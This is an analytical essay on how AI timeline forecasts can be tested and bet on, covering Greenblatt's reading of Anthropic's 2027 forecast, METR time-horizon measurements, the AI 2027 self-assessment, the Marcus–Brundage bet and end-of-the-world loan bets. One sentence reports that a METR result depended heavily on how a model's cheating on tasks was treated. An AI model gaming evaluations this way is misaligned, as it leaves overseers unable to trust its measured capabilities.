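Anthropic's description of powerful AI comes from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. It would work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such a system could automate three kinds of work:

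- AI research and development, with virtually no human help and about as fast as people would do it, or faster;
- in most scientific fields, the research that any one company's staff could do remotely;
- the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, so the July date allows extra time. If AI could automate AI research but not office work, his rule would leave the forecast neither clearly false nor clearly true. Someone also has to judge what counts as obvious. Greenblatt thinks AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside the companies, because the companies will try hard to automate it as soon as they can.

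Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but Anthropic said in its formal submission only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei wrote in his essay that it might take much longer. Greenblatt settled on about 50% for Anthropic. His own estimate was 6%, although he thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years.

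### Milestones for 2026

Anthropic hadn't published forecasts for early or mid-2026, except for one about code, so Greenblatt wrote a timeline that he thought its view implied. It ends with powerful AI in March 2027:

| Date | Speed of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (the start) | 1.3× | Half of those that take a person 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | Most of those that take a day |
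| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Most of those that take two weeks, and nearly all that take a day or two |
| September 2026 | 5× | Most of those that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | AI can replace them | Virtually all, much faster than people |

A speed of 3× means AI helps the company as much as if its research engineers did everything, including meetings, three times as fast. The task lengths are for an engineer with the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. As an example for June, Greenblatt suggested writing production-ready software to run DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, on a chip designed by Amazon.

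He derived the dates from *AI 2027* because he thought its picture of AI speeding up AI research was close to Anthropic's. In that scenario, AI reaches roughly the level of "powerful AI" in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 was about where the scenario was in June 2025. That left 27 months in the scenario but only 17 in Anthropic's forecast, so he compressed the remaining timeline to about 60% of its length. In the scenario, AI automates coding six months before powerful AI arrives. He shortened that gap to three and a half months, which put automated coding at roughly the start of December 2026. He then filled in the earlier dates by assuming that progress would gradually speed up.

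This path is very steep. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, so going from 1.5 hours to 80 between October and June takes 5.7 doublings, or one every six weeks.

### The rival forecast

Greenblatt doubted the timeline mainly because of METR's time-horizon trend. He extrapolated that at the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on METR's 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on its 3-hour tasks. In August 2025, METR had put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). He therefore expected the time horizons to double about every six months.

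He guessed that horizons on ordinary engineering tasks inside an AI company were about half as long as on METR's tests, since METR's tasks are tidier and easier to check. Sixteen hours on METR's scale would then be about a day's work at Anthropic. His median forecast for December 2026 was that AI would typically manage tasks of nearly a day and make engineers 1.75 times as fast. That is close to the steep timeline's forecast for March. Because the two forecasts diverged so quickly, he expected to learn a fair amount during 2026.

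He also wrote down how he would react. If the June milestones came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the steep timeline, he would shorten his timelines, and he thought Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

### What METR measured

The trend forecast was much too slow. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revised a January forecast because of that estimate. In May, METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had reached Greenblatt's extrapolated level for December about seven months early.

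Some of the difference may come from a change in the test. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones. METR had earlier estimated a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year, and *METR Time Horizons* put the new rate at ten times a year. According to the AI Futures Project, the revision was also one reason Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

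After the spring, METR's measurements were of little help in judging which forecast was closer. METR (2026) found that its June result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Greenblatt had anticipated that METR might run out of hard tasks by the end of 2026 and had planned to use other benchmarks and reports from users.

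The steep timeline was much too fast. The best evidence is METR's review of Anthropic, which ended on 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous work, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Under the timeline, AI would by then have been doing most engineering tasks that take many months and would have been about to replace the engineers.

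Figures from other companies suggest even shorter tasks. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These aren't directly comparable with METR's 3 hours, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures reflect specialists' times, OpenAI's 16 minutes could correspond to as much as 2 hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale. That is still far below the timeline's requirement for September, which was tasks of a few weeks at a 90% success rate.

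### Tasks that AI can check for itself

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), published in spring 2026, Greenblatt admitted a large mistake. He had expected the 50% time horizon to be about 4 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly well over 100 times, when the task needed no new ideas.

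AI does so well on these tasks because it can write tests, run its program, fix what fails and repeat. A bad decision seldom ruins the project, because a later test is likely to expose it. On other work, AI often has poor judgement and doesn't notice its mistakes.

Greenblatt saw the difference in his own trials. On two big software projects, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research task whose result was just as easy to check, it made only a few days to a week of progress, mostly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

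Multiplying METR's 12-hour reading by 20 gives 240 hours, or about six working weeks, on the easily checked tasks. Greenblatt now thought horizons on tasks inside AI companies were 2 or 3 times shorter than METR's, which gives 4 to 6 hours. The same model could therefore look close to the steep timeline or far behind it, depending on which tasks people used to judge it.

One of the milestones had this problem. The timeline had AI rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch in October or November 2026, just before it automated engineering. (A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run.) By March, Claude had written a compiler for the language C almost entirely by itself, while people were still doing much of the engineering at Anthropic. Writing a C compiler is probably easier, but it is the same kind of work. Someone using only this milestone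 might have concluded that AI was months ahead of the timeline.

Greenblatt moved towards shorter timelines, as he had said he would. He raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

### Faster engineers and faster research

Several figures from 2026 describe how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

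Taken literally, the 12-fold figure is more than twice the steep timeline's 5-fold figure for September. But METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic in May for its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

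Even if engineers really were much faster, research would speed up by less, because it also involves waiting for experiments and deciding what to try. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A simple model shows how this can happen. If engineering takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times as fast, while everything else stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

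$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With *f* = 0.46 and *s* = 10, this is 1.7, which matches his estimate. Even instant engineering would raise it only to 1.85. On these numbers, faster engineering alone couldn't double the pace of research, so a doubling would suggest that AI also helps with other parts of research, or that something besides AI has changed.

METR estimated that the overall pace was about double, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that share. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But the index consists of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast. Naam cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs explain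 much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain much of it.

Anthropic's statements show how hard it would be to settle a bet on such a figure. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Settling a bet on "a factor of 2 by August" would have required estimating the speedup to within 2%, which nobody can do.

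An outsider couldn't have checked the result anyway. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it would have given other companies a roadmap for going faster, ETV Bharat reports. That is a serious reason, but without that evidence, bettors would need a judge with access to the company's private data.

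### Why the share of code was a poor milestone

Amodei did make one prediction that people could check before 2027. In March 2025 he said that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of code, and that within twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. In November Greenblatt believed that the 90% prediction hadn't come true, though he found the matter complicated.

He also thought it was a bad measure, because the share of lines AI writes has no clear relation to how much useful work gets done. AI probably already wrote most of the code Anthropic's engineers committed to its shared codebase, yet staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster.

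Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day and spends two of them typing code. AI takes over 90% of the typing, which saves 1.8 hours, but the engineer needs an extra hour to check the results. The same work now takes 7.2 hours, so the engineer is only 11% faster. AI at another company might also write 90% of the code but need hardly any checking, and it might choose what to build as well.

The prediction also leaves open whose code counts, and whether a line in a throwaway script counts as much as a line in an important program. Greenblatt could measure speed and task length instead, but those are harder to observe, which is probably why people keep quoting the share of code.

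The milestone hardly distinguishes the two sides. In the steep timeline, engineers write very little code by hand in March 2026, and Greenblatt expected roughly the same by December.

### How the authors of "AI 2027" graded themselves

*AI 2027* published its own milestones in April 2025, which made checking it easier than Greenblatt's task. Its self-assessment in early 2026 graded the milestones for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. A result of 100% would mean progress was exactly on schedule, and 50% would mean it was half as fast.

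SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing real software bugs, is an example. A commenter in tdo's thread noted in August 2025 that the best score had been about 64% when the scenario came out and was supposed to reach 85% by the end of the month, but stood at 75%. It had risen 11 points instead of 21, about half the increase in the scenario.

Across all the numerical predictions, the authors put the pace at about 65% by averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They preferred 65% because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought mattered less than what AI could do. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. Descriptive predictions are harder to grade, and the authors were judging their own work.

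Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would delay the scenario without refuting it. The period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of falling within 2027. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In August 2026 they graded the scenario again and found a pace of 70–90%, but they had dropped some older predictions, so the two grades aren't strictly comparable. One prediction that clearly failed was that China would bring its AI companies together in a single national effort by mid-2026. After METR's report in November, Zvi judged that AI's speedup of research was several months ahead of the scenario. Progress can therefore be behind the scenario on benchmarks but ahead of it on research speed, and a grade depends on how much weight each gets.

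Even with this many milestones, the authors guessed early in 2026 that it would still be hard at the end of the year to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

### When the critic writes the milestones

Greenblatt's timeline is his reconstruction of Anthropic's view. He tried to be fair, and assumed AI would have a larger effect on productivity than he himself believed because he thought Anthropic would assume that. But he chose the scenario, the compression and the examples, and Anthropic never agreed to any of them. If Anthropic misses the September milestone, it can fairly answer that it never predicted it.

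Anthropic can also say that it never gave powerful AI a 50% chance, which affects how much a failure should count against it. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, the likelihood ratio in favour of Greenblatt's 6% will be 1.9 against a forecast of 50%, but only 1.25 against a forecast of 25%. An observer who started with equal trust in both views would end up with 65% on Greenblatt's in the first case and 56% in the second. Neither result would show that Anthropic's way of thinking about AI was wrong, because a forecaster who gives events a 50% chance should expect half of them not to happen.

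For the same reason, missing one of Greenblatt's dates by a few weeks is only weak evidence against the forecast. He designed the timeline as a middle path, so someone who held the view he describes would expect slower progress about half the time. A stricter test would use the slowest path that still reaches the endpoint. The forecaster could name the latest month in which AI might first complete most two-week tasks and still become "powerful AI" by July 2027. If AI still couldn't complete most of those tasks by the end of that month, the forecast would almost certainly be wrong.

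Such a test works only if progress is fairly smooth. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic wasn't counting on a sudden breakthrough, but someone who is can see every 2026 milestone missed and still expect powerful AI in 2027. His own 6% estimate partly depends on a breakthrough, since he thought powerful AI that soon would probably need one. Suppose he gave the June milestones a 10% chance. He would raise his estimate to 15% if they were met, so that outcome accounts for only 1.5 of his 6 percentage points. Missing them should lower his estimate only to 5%, because he, unlike the forecaster he describes, didn't consider them a necessary step.

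Greenblatt asked Anthropic to correct his reading and to publish its own intermediate predictions. He wrote that he would keep more trust in forecasters who published such predictions and then admitted their misses, even large ones.

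## Odds, payment and judges

Greenblatt staked only his reputation on his forecasts for 2026, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did on the olympiad. Betting money makes overstatement costly. Someone can call an event "almost certain" for years without losing anything, but if they back it at 10:1 and are wrong, they pay ten times what the other side staked. In a 2016 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan even called people who won't bet on their beliefs "knaves".

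A reader answered that a person can be confident and still dislike risk. Suppose somebody has $1,000 in savings, and halving them would hurt as much as doubling them would help. This person needs to be 63% confident of winning, rather than 50%, before staking $500 at even odds. If the stake is too small to hurt, the bet is weak evidence of confidence. One of Caplan's readers complained of this about a $100 bet that ran for thirteen years.

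The public record of a bet can matter more than the money. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer wrote that he was offering the bet because nothing else makes people take scepticism about AI seriously.

But the odds someone offers show only how confident they are, not why. When Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against short timelines, some readers called the offer misleading because it contained no argument for long ones. Barnett replied that they had meant it only as a bet, and that people would offer far fewer bets if each one required hours of writing. That is reasonable, but it left readers unable to examine the reasons for his confidence.

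### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

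A bettor's break-even probability is the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the winnings. For Brundage this is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least that confident. Marcus's acceptance shows only that he puts Brundage's chance of winning below 91%, whether at 5% or 85%. The two men later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

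Marcus's other forecasts are better evidence of what he thinks. He predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Jessica Taylor graded this as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. Soon after the bet began, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At those odds, a fair stake for Brundage against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410.

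In a footnote, both men promise to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charities. This doesn't change the break-even probability. If each thinks the other's charity does half as much good per dollar as his own, both stakes are effectively halved. Brundage is then risking the equivalent of $10,000 to gain the equivalent of $1,000, which is still 10:1.

### The ten tasks in late 2026

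Marcus had proposed most of the tasks in earlier essays. He and Brundage left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that progress in hardware wouldn't decide the result. Nobody seems to have run the full tests, so the middle column gives rough estimates:

| Task | Late 2026 | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, explain its characters and twists, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Probably feasible | How a system shows that it knows when to laugh |
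| Reliably answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Probably done | How many wrong answers to allow |
| Write engaging biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, with no invented facts | Close | How many pieces to check |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Partly shown | How many games count as "almost any" |
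| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably feasible, since a program can look up every citation | Whom a brief must persuade |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert or from a plain description | Long programs, yes; bug-free ones, doubtful | Whether "bug-free" is literal |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | Not shown | Almost everything |
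| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown | Almost everything |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Not clearly shown | Almost everything |
| Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close, perhaps done | How much background reading to allow |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must also involve "little or no" human help.

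Reading a novel is the task AI can most likely do already. Taylor thought that AI could perhaps already pass it at the end of 2025. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that AI can work out unfamiliar game rules. But the agents that won at *Slay the Spire 2* on its easiest setting used a harness built for that game, and nobody has shown that AI can do the same in nearly every game.

The coding task depends on reliability. In the spring, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that by the end of 2026 he expected AI to have an even chance of completing some easily checked software projects that would take a person years. He expected it to reach a 90% success rate only on those that would take a person hours or days. A 10,000-line program usually takes a person weeks or months to write, and few professionals would promise one with no bugs.

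The writing tasks look furthest away. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI clearly couldn't yet write a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* in August, and that is a far lower standard than a Pulitzer. The nearest thing to a Nobel-caliber discovery may be the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge in November. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and Alpoge's part may have been more than "little".

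Because Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, he needs at least one of these three even if AI does all the other seven. If each of the seven has a 95% chance, each of the three has a 50% chance, and all ten are independent, Brundage has a 74% chance of winning. To reach his break-even of 91%, he would have to give each of the three about a 73% chance. A reader commented under the post that these tasks go beyond AGI and verge on superintelligence, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

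### What the judges have to decide

A panel of judges, whom both men must accept, will settle the bet. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide. The committees that award the prizes will be little help to them. Nobel committees often wait decades to honour a discovery, and nobody can tell within a few months whether a new idea has shifted a paradigm. "Pulitzer-caliber" could mean as good as a typical winner or as good as the weakest winner of the past twenty years. To make this more exact, former Pulitzer jurors could read the AI's novel among forthcoming novels by past finalists, without knowing which one came from a machine.

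The judges also have to decide whether AI could have done tasks that nobody had it do. Marcus and Brundage agreed that a task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, meaning about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. This prevents Brundage from losing merely because no company found it profitable to have AI write obituaries, for example. The judges can ask someone to run the system to produce a legal brief, but it is hard to see how anybody could know that AI was able to write a great novel without reading one it had written. Trials of all ten tasks could cost $10 million in computing, far more than the $22,000 that changes hands in the bet, so the judges will probably have to rely on opinion for some of them.

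It is also unclear whether the million dollars is for one book or for adapting a system that could then write many.

Ten entirely separate systems wouldn't satisfy the terms, though the agreement allows some tailoring to each task. The judges may rule on how general a system is, which could become important. In 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores, and even correct solutions to open mathematical problems, don't establish general intelligence, because that requires flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. But Marcus had already agreed in the bet that success on eight of these tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality, and readers can hold him to that if Brundage wins.

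The mathematics task changed soon after publication. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how it was set up. One difficulty is that a proof may depend on hundreds of pages of earlier results that nobody has translated into computer-checkable form. Even a system that interpreted the proof correctly might first have to translate years of other people's work. After Litt discussed the problem with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rest on existing formal libraries, or that a reader can trace back to them in at most *N* extra pages. The published terms don't specify *N*.

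The system must now convert all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. A system that converts 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, a system would need to convert about 96.6% of them.

The agreement doesn't name any judges. By the time the two men have to choose them, one may expect to lose and could reject every candidate. Naming the judges at the start would avoid this, as would naming someone with the power to appoint them.

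Other bettors rely on a single judge. Caplan has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Under the terms printed in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan himself decides whether it is "plausible" that the economy changed enough. That saves the cost of a panel, but Karnofsky has to trust his opponent's honesty for two decades. Taylor lists a $1,000 bet that depends on whether Litt says, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced interesting mathematical research. Litt is an expert whom both bettors accept. But he isn't entirely disinterested, because Taylor also lists a bet between him and Besiroglu on whether AI will be able to write papers good enough for a top mathematics journal by about the same date.

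### Winnings that arrive too late

Offers to bet on AGI often seem generous to people with short timelines, but many of them refuse. One reason is that money may be worth little to them once they have won, because they may expect to be dead or to live in a world so rich or changed that $1,000 makes no difference.

Suppose a bettor gives transformative AI a probability *p* of arriving by the deadline. The bettor stakes *S* on it, and the winnings *W* will be worth only a fraction *v* of their face value if it arrives. The expected gain is

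$$p\,v\,W-(1-p)\,S$$

which is positive only if

$$\frac{W}{S}>\frac{1-p}{p\,v}$$

With *p* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.1, the payout must be more than ten times the stake. A bettor who gave AGI the same 50% chance but valued the winnings in full would accept anything better than even odds. The minimum payout, as a multiple of the stake, rises quickly as *v* falls:

| Probability of transformative AI | Winnings keep full value | Half their value | A tenth of their value |
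|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 23 |

A sceptic who gives AGI a probability *q* can offer at most (1 − *q*)/*q* times the stake without expecting to lose money. That is 19 times the stake at 5%, but only 9 times at 10%. The bettor who needs ten times the stake can therefore make a deal with the first sceptic but not with the second, even though the bettor's forecast and the second sceptic's are 40 percentage points apart. Refusing the second sceptic's offer doesn't show that the bettor was exaggerating.

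Kokotajlo once explained why he couldn't find a useful bet. He gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return", after which nobody could change how AI turned out, would come by 2030. He valued money at roughly zero after that point, which made *v* zero, so no payout would have been enough. Payment in advance didn't help either, since he could get a cheaper loan elsewhere and didn't need money for his research. He had already bought shares in Google, but they too could only bring him more money.

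He lacked knowledge, and capable people to work on what he thought urgent. He suggested that someone with longer timelines could spend five years acting as if his were right, after which he would act as if theirs were right. But he would have to keep his side of the deal only if he turned out to be wrong, and by then the other person would have spent five years on work they may consider mistaken. He also discussed paying up to $4,000 for about four hours of conversation with a researcher whose timelines seemed longer than his own. The researcher offered to talk for free once their schedule was clearer, and it turned out that the two might not disagree much.

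Bets on milestones before AGI mostly avoid the problem, because money should still be useful when they pay out. The person who took Barnett and Besiroglu's bet for 2030 said he was betting only that there would have been "frightening progress" towards an AI takeover by then, not that it would have happened.

### Payment now, repayment later

Another remedy is to pay the pessimist first. *Betting on bad futures* describes this arrangement for two people who disagree about whether the world will end. The one who expects it to end takes the money now and enjoys it, then repays it with interest and a penalty if the world doesn't end.

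Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Yudkowsky. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that escapes human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The terms are careful about odd cases:

- If any biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface, Caplan wins.
- If someone deliberately ends the world with an AGI that obeys them, Caplan also wins, though he couldn't collect.
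- If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir owes the money, provided that the heir inherited more than $200 from him.

The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's forecast than it seems. He wrote in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan had kept winning his. He joked that he wanted to use Caplan's record to save the world, and warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong belief.

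Another problem was that Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate that doubles money in thirteen years. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* makes the point more generally. Paying $100 now for $200 in ten years has the same cash flows as a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end.

This limits what anyone can learn from the terms. If Yudkowsky had no other way to borrow and valued a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030, the deal would have been worth taking only if he gave the end of the world at least a 50% chance. But if he could have borrowed $100 elsewhere at 3% above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200 if the world survived, and nobody would collect either debt if it didn't. The ordinary loan is better at any probability of doom below 100%, so a pessimist may decline a bet like Caplan's because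 he can borrow at a lower rate elsewhere.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a larger bet, made in 2024. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thought it about 90% likely to cause doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million.

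Grilo also worked out how much default he could tolerate. He assumed his investments would otherwise earn 5% a year above inflation. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, they would grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or about 1.2. Full repayment would return twice his money, so he needed to recover 1.2/2, or 60%, of what Colbourn would owe, and he expected to recover 90%.

For Colbourn, the terms amount to a loan at about 21% a year above inflation. A commenter called this a bad bet because Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 and paid back roughly €15,000. In a reply that Grilo quotes, Colbourn says that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, though he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at a rate that was then about 10% but could rise. He also wanted to show how serious he was, and he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than €20,000 in 2028.

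Another commenter objected to bets whose real purpose is publicity. If people accept bad terms to advertise a cause, others can't infer their beliefs from the terms. Colbourn denied that his terms were bad. He thought there was about a 50% chance he would never have to repay, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

The lender has the opposite worry, that a borrower who is sure the world will end has reason to spend the money and may have nothing left when the debt comes due. One commenter argued that such a bet benefits a pessimist only if they plan to spend everything first, because people gain from money only by spending it. The pessimists who benefit most are therefore the least able to repay. Colbourn said he would keep about half of his money for the long term and would honour the debt.

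Some people who wanted to bet against Colbourn asked for a building as security. One participant in the discussion had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that such a contract wouldn't be enforceable. iter.ca suggests a mortgage that defers as much repayment as possible, since banks already know how to secure mortgages against land, though few still offer this kind.

In 2026 Colbourn accepted a similar bet from Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, by 1 January 2030. Over less than four years, that earns Caplan at least 19% a year if Colbourn pays, compared with 5.5% from Yudkowsky. Greater fear of AI may explain part of the difference, but Colbourn's trouble with banks could also explain much of it. Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy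 the last years, as he thinks they should if they took their view seriously. Kokotajlo would answer that he has no use for the money.

### Stakes that wait for years

Even bettors who will value their winnings in full may dislike waiting for them. In the 2030 version of their bet on AI milestones, Barnett and Besiroglu put up $500 against $1,500 from the person who expected AI to succeed. That person needed to be 75% confident (1,500/2,000) to break even on average. Winning $500 on a $1,500 stake over about 7.7 years would be a return of 3.8% a year before inflation. A reader pointed out that an index fund would probably do better.

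If the bettor had to set aside $1,500 in cash, the bet would earn less than Grilo's 5% even if the bettor were certain to win. Over 7.7 years, $1,500 would grow to about $2,180 at that rate, while the winner of the bet would have $2,000. Bettors who only promise to pay can keep their money invested until the bet is settled, but each has to trust the other to have it then.

Long Bets, a website for long-term wagers in which the winnings go to charity, deals with this by investing the stakes. According to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, half of the growth goes to the foundation that runs the site, and the other half is added to the eventual donation. But the site accepts only even odds, so Marcus and Brundage couldn't have made their 10:1 bet there. Nor could two people bet if one gives an event 60% and the other gives it 95%, because both would want the same side.

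Barnett and Besiroglu offered a series of two-year contracts as a different way to avoid the wait. Besiroglu had described the method shortly before in *Tamay's Shortform* (Tamay, 2022), using five-year periods as his example. The bettors agree on odds for a distant event and later report their current odds to an intermediary, who reveals both at once. Either bettor can then end the bet, and the payment depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds.

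Suppose two people make a $1,000 contract on AGI by 2035 at an agreed probability of 40%. Two years later, one reports 70% and the other 30%. The average is 50%, ten points above the agreed figure, so the one who bet against AGI pays the other $100. Each must also accept further bets, on either side, at the figure they reported, which discourages lying. If the person who believes 70% reports 90% instead, the other can sell them a second contract for $900 that the buyer thinks is worth only $700.

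The payments also come while money is still useful, which may not be true of winnings after AGI. But a reader, MichaelStJules, found that money can change hands when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose one person believes 60% throughout, the other believes 38%, and they agreed on 40%. If both report honestly, the average is 49%, and the sceptic owes $90 even though there has been no news. Besiroglu replied, correctly, that better terms improve the expected return in any bet, but an outsider could still mistake the $90 payment for evidence about AI. MichaelStJules suggested betting on how a public forecast, such as Metaculus's, will change.

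Another reader, Dagon, doubted that two people who consider each other irrational would move towards the truth on a question that nobody can test yet. He preferred to look for short-term events they disagree about.

### If companies slow down on purpose

Someone who offered to take Barnett and Besiroglu's bet for 2030 asked to add a condition that the bet would be void if the leading laboratories deliberately slowed their work on AGI. He didn't expect them to do this, but he didn't want a financial reason to hope they wouldn't.

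The condition would also change what the bet measures. Suppose somebody thinks the milestones have a 60% chance of being met by 2030, and that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent them. If a slowdown voids the bet, only the other 80% of cases count, so the chance of winning rises to 0.6/0.8, or 75%. At odds where a bettor needs a 75% chance of winning to break even, this person would expect to break even with the condition and lose money without it.

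Whether the clause is fair depends on what the two sides disagree about. Lifland and his colleagues now forecast how fast AI will develop if nobody holds it back, so a deadline missed because of a pause wouldn't count against them. But Barnett's timelines were long partly because he expected regulation to slow AI down. Such a slowdown would be one way for his forecast to come true, and the clause would deny him his winnings.

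OpenAI and Anthropic each say they paused some training in the summer of 2026 over safety concerns, so anyone drafting a clause that voids a bet if AI training slows now has to specify how large a slowdown counts. A two-week pause at one company shouldn't void a bet that runs for years, but a losing bettor would be tempted to claim that it did. The bettors could instead ignore pauses shorter than three months and extend the deadline by the length of any longer one, if a named referee confirms that most of the leading companies had stopped training larger models.

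The bet between Marcus and Brundage has no such clause, although Brundage wrote in the same post that AI progress should have "brakes". If governments take his advice and AI can do only seven of the tasks at the end of 2027, he will still owe $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.
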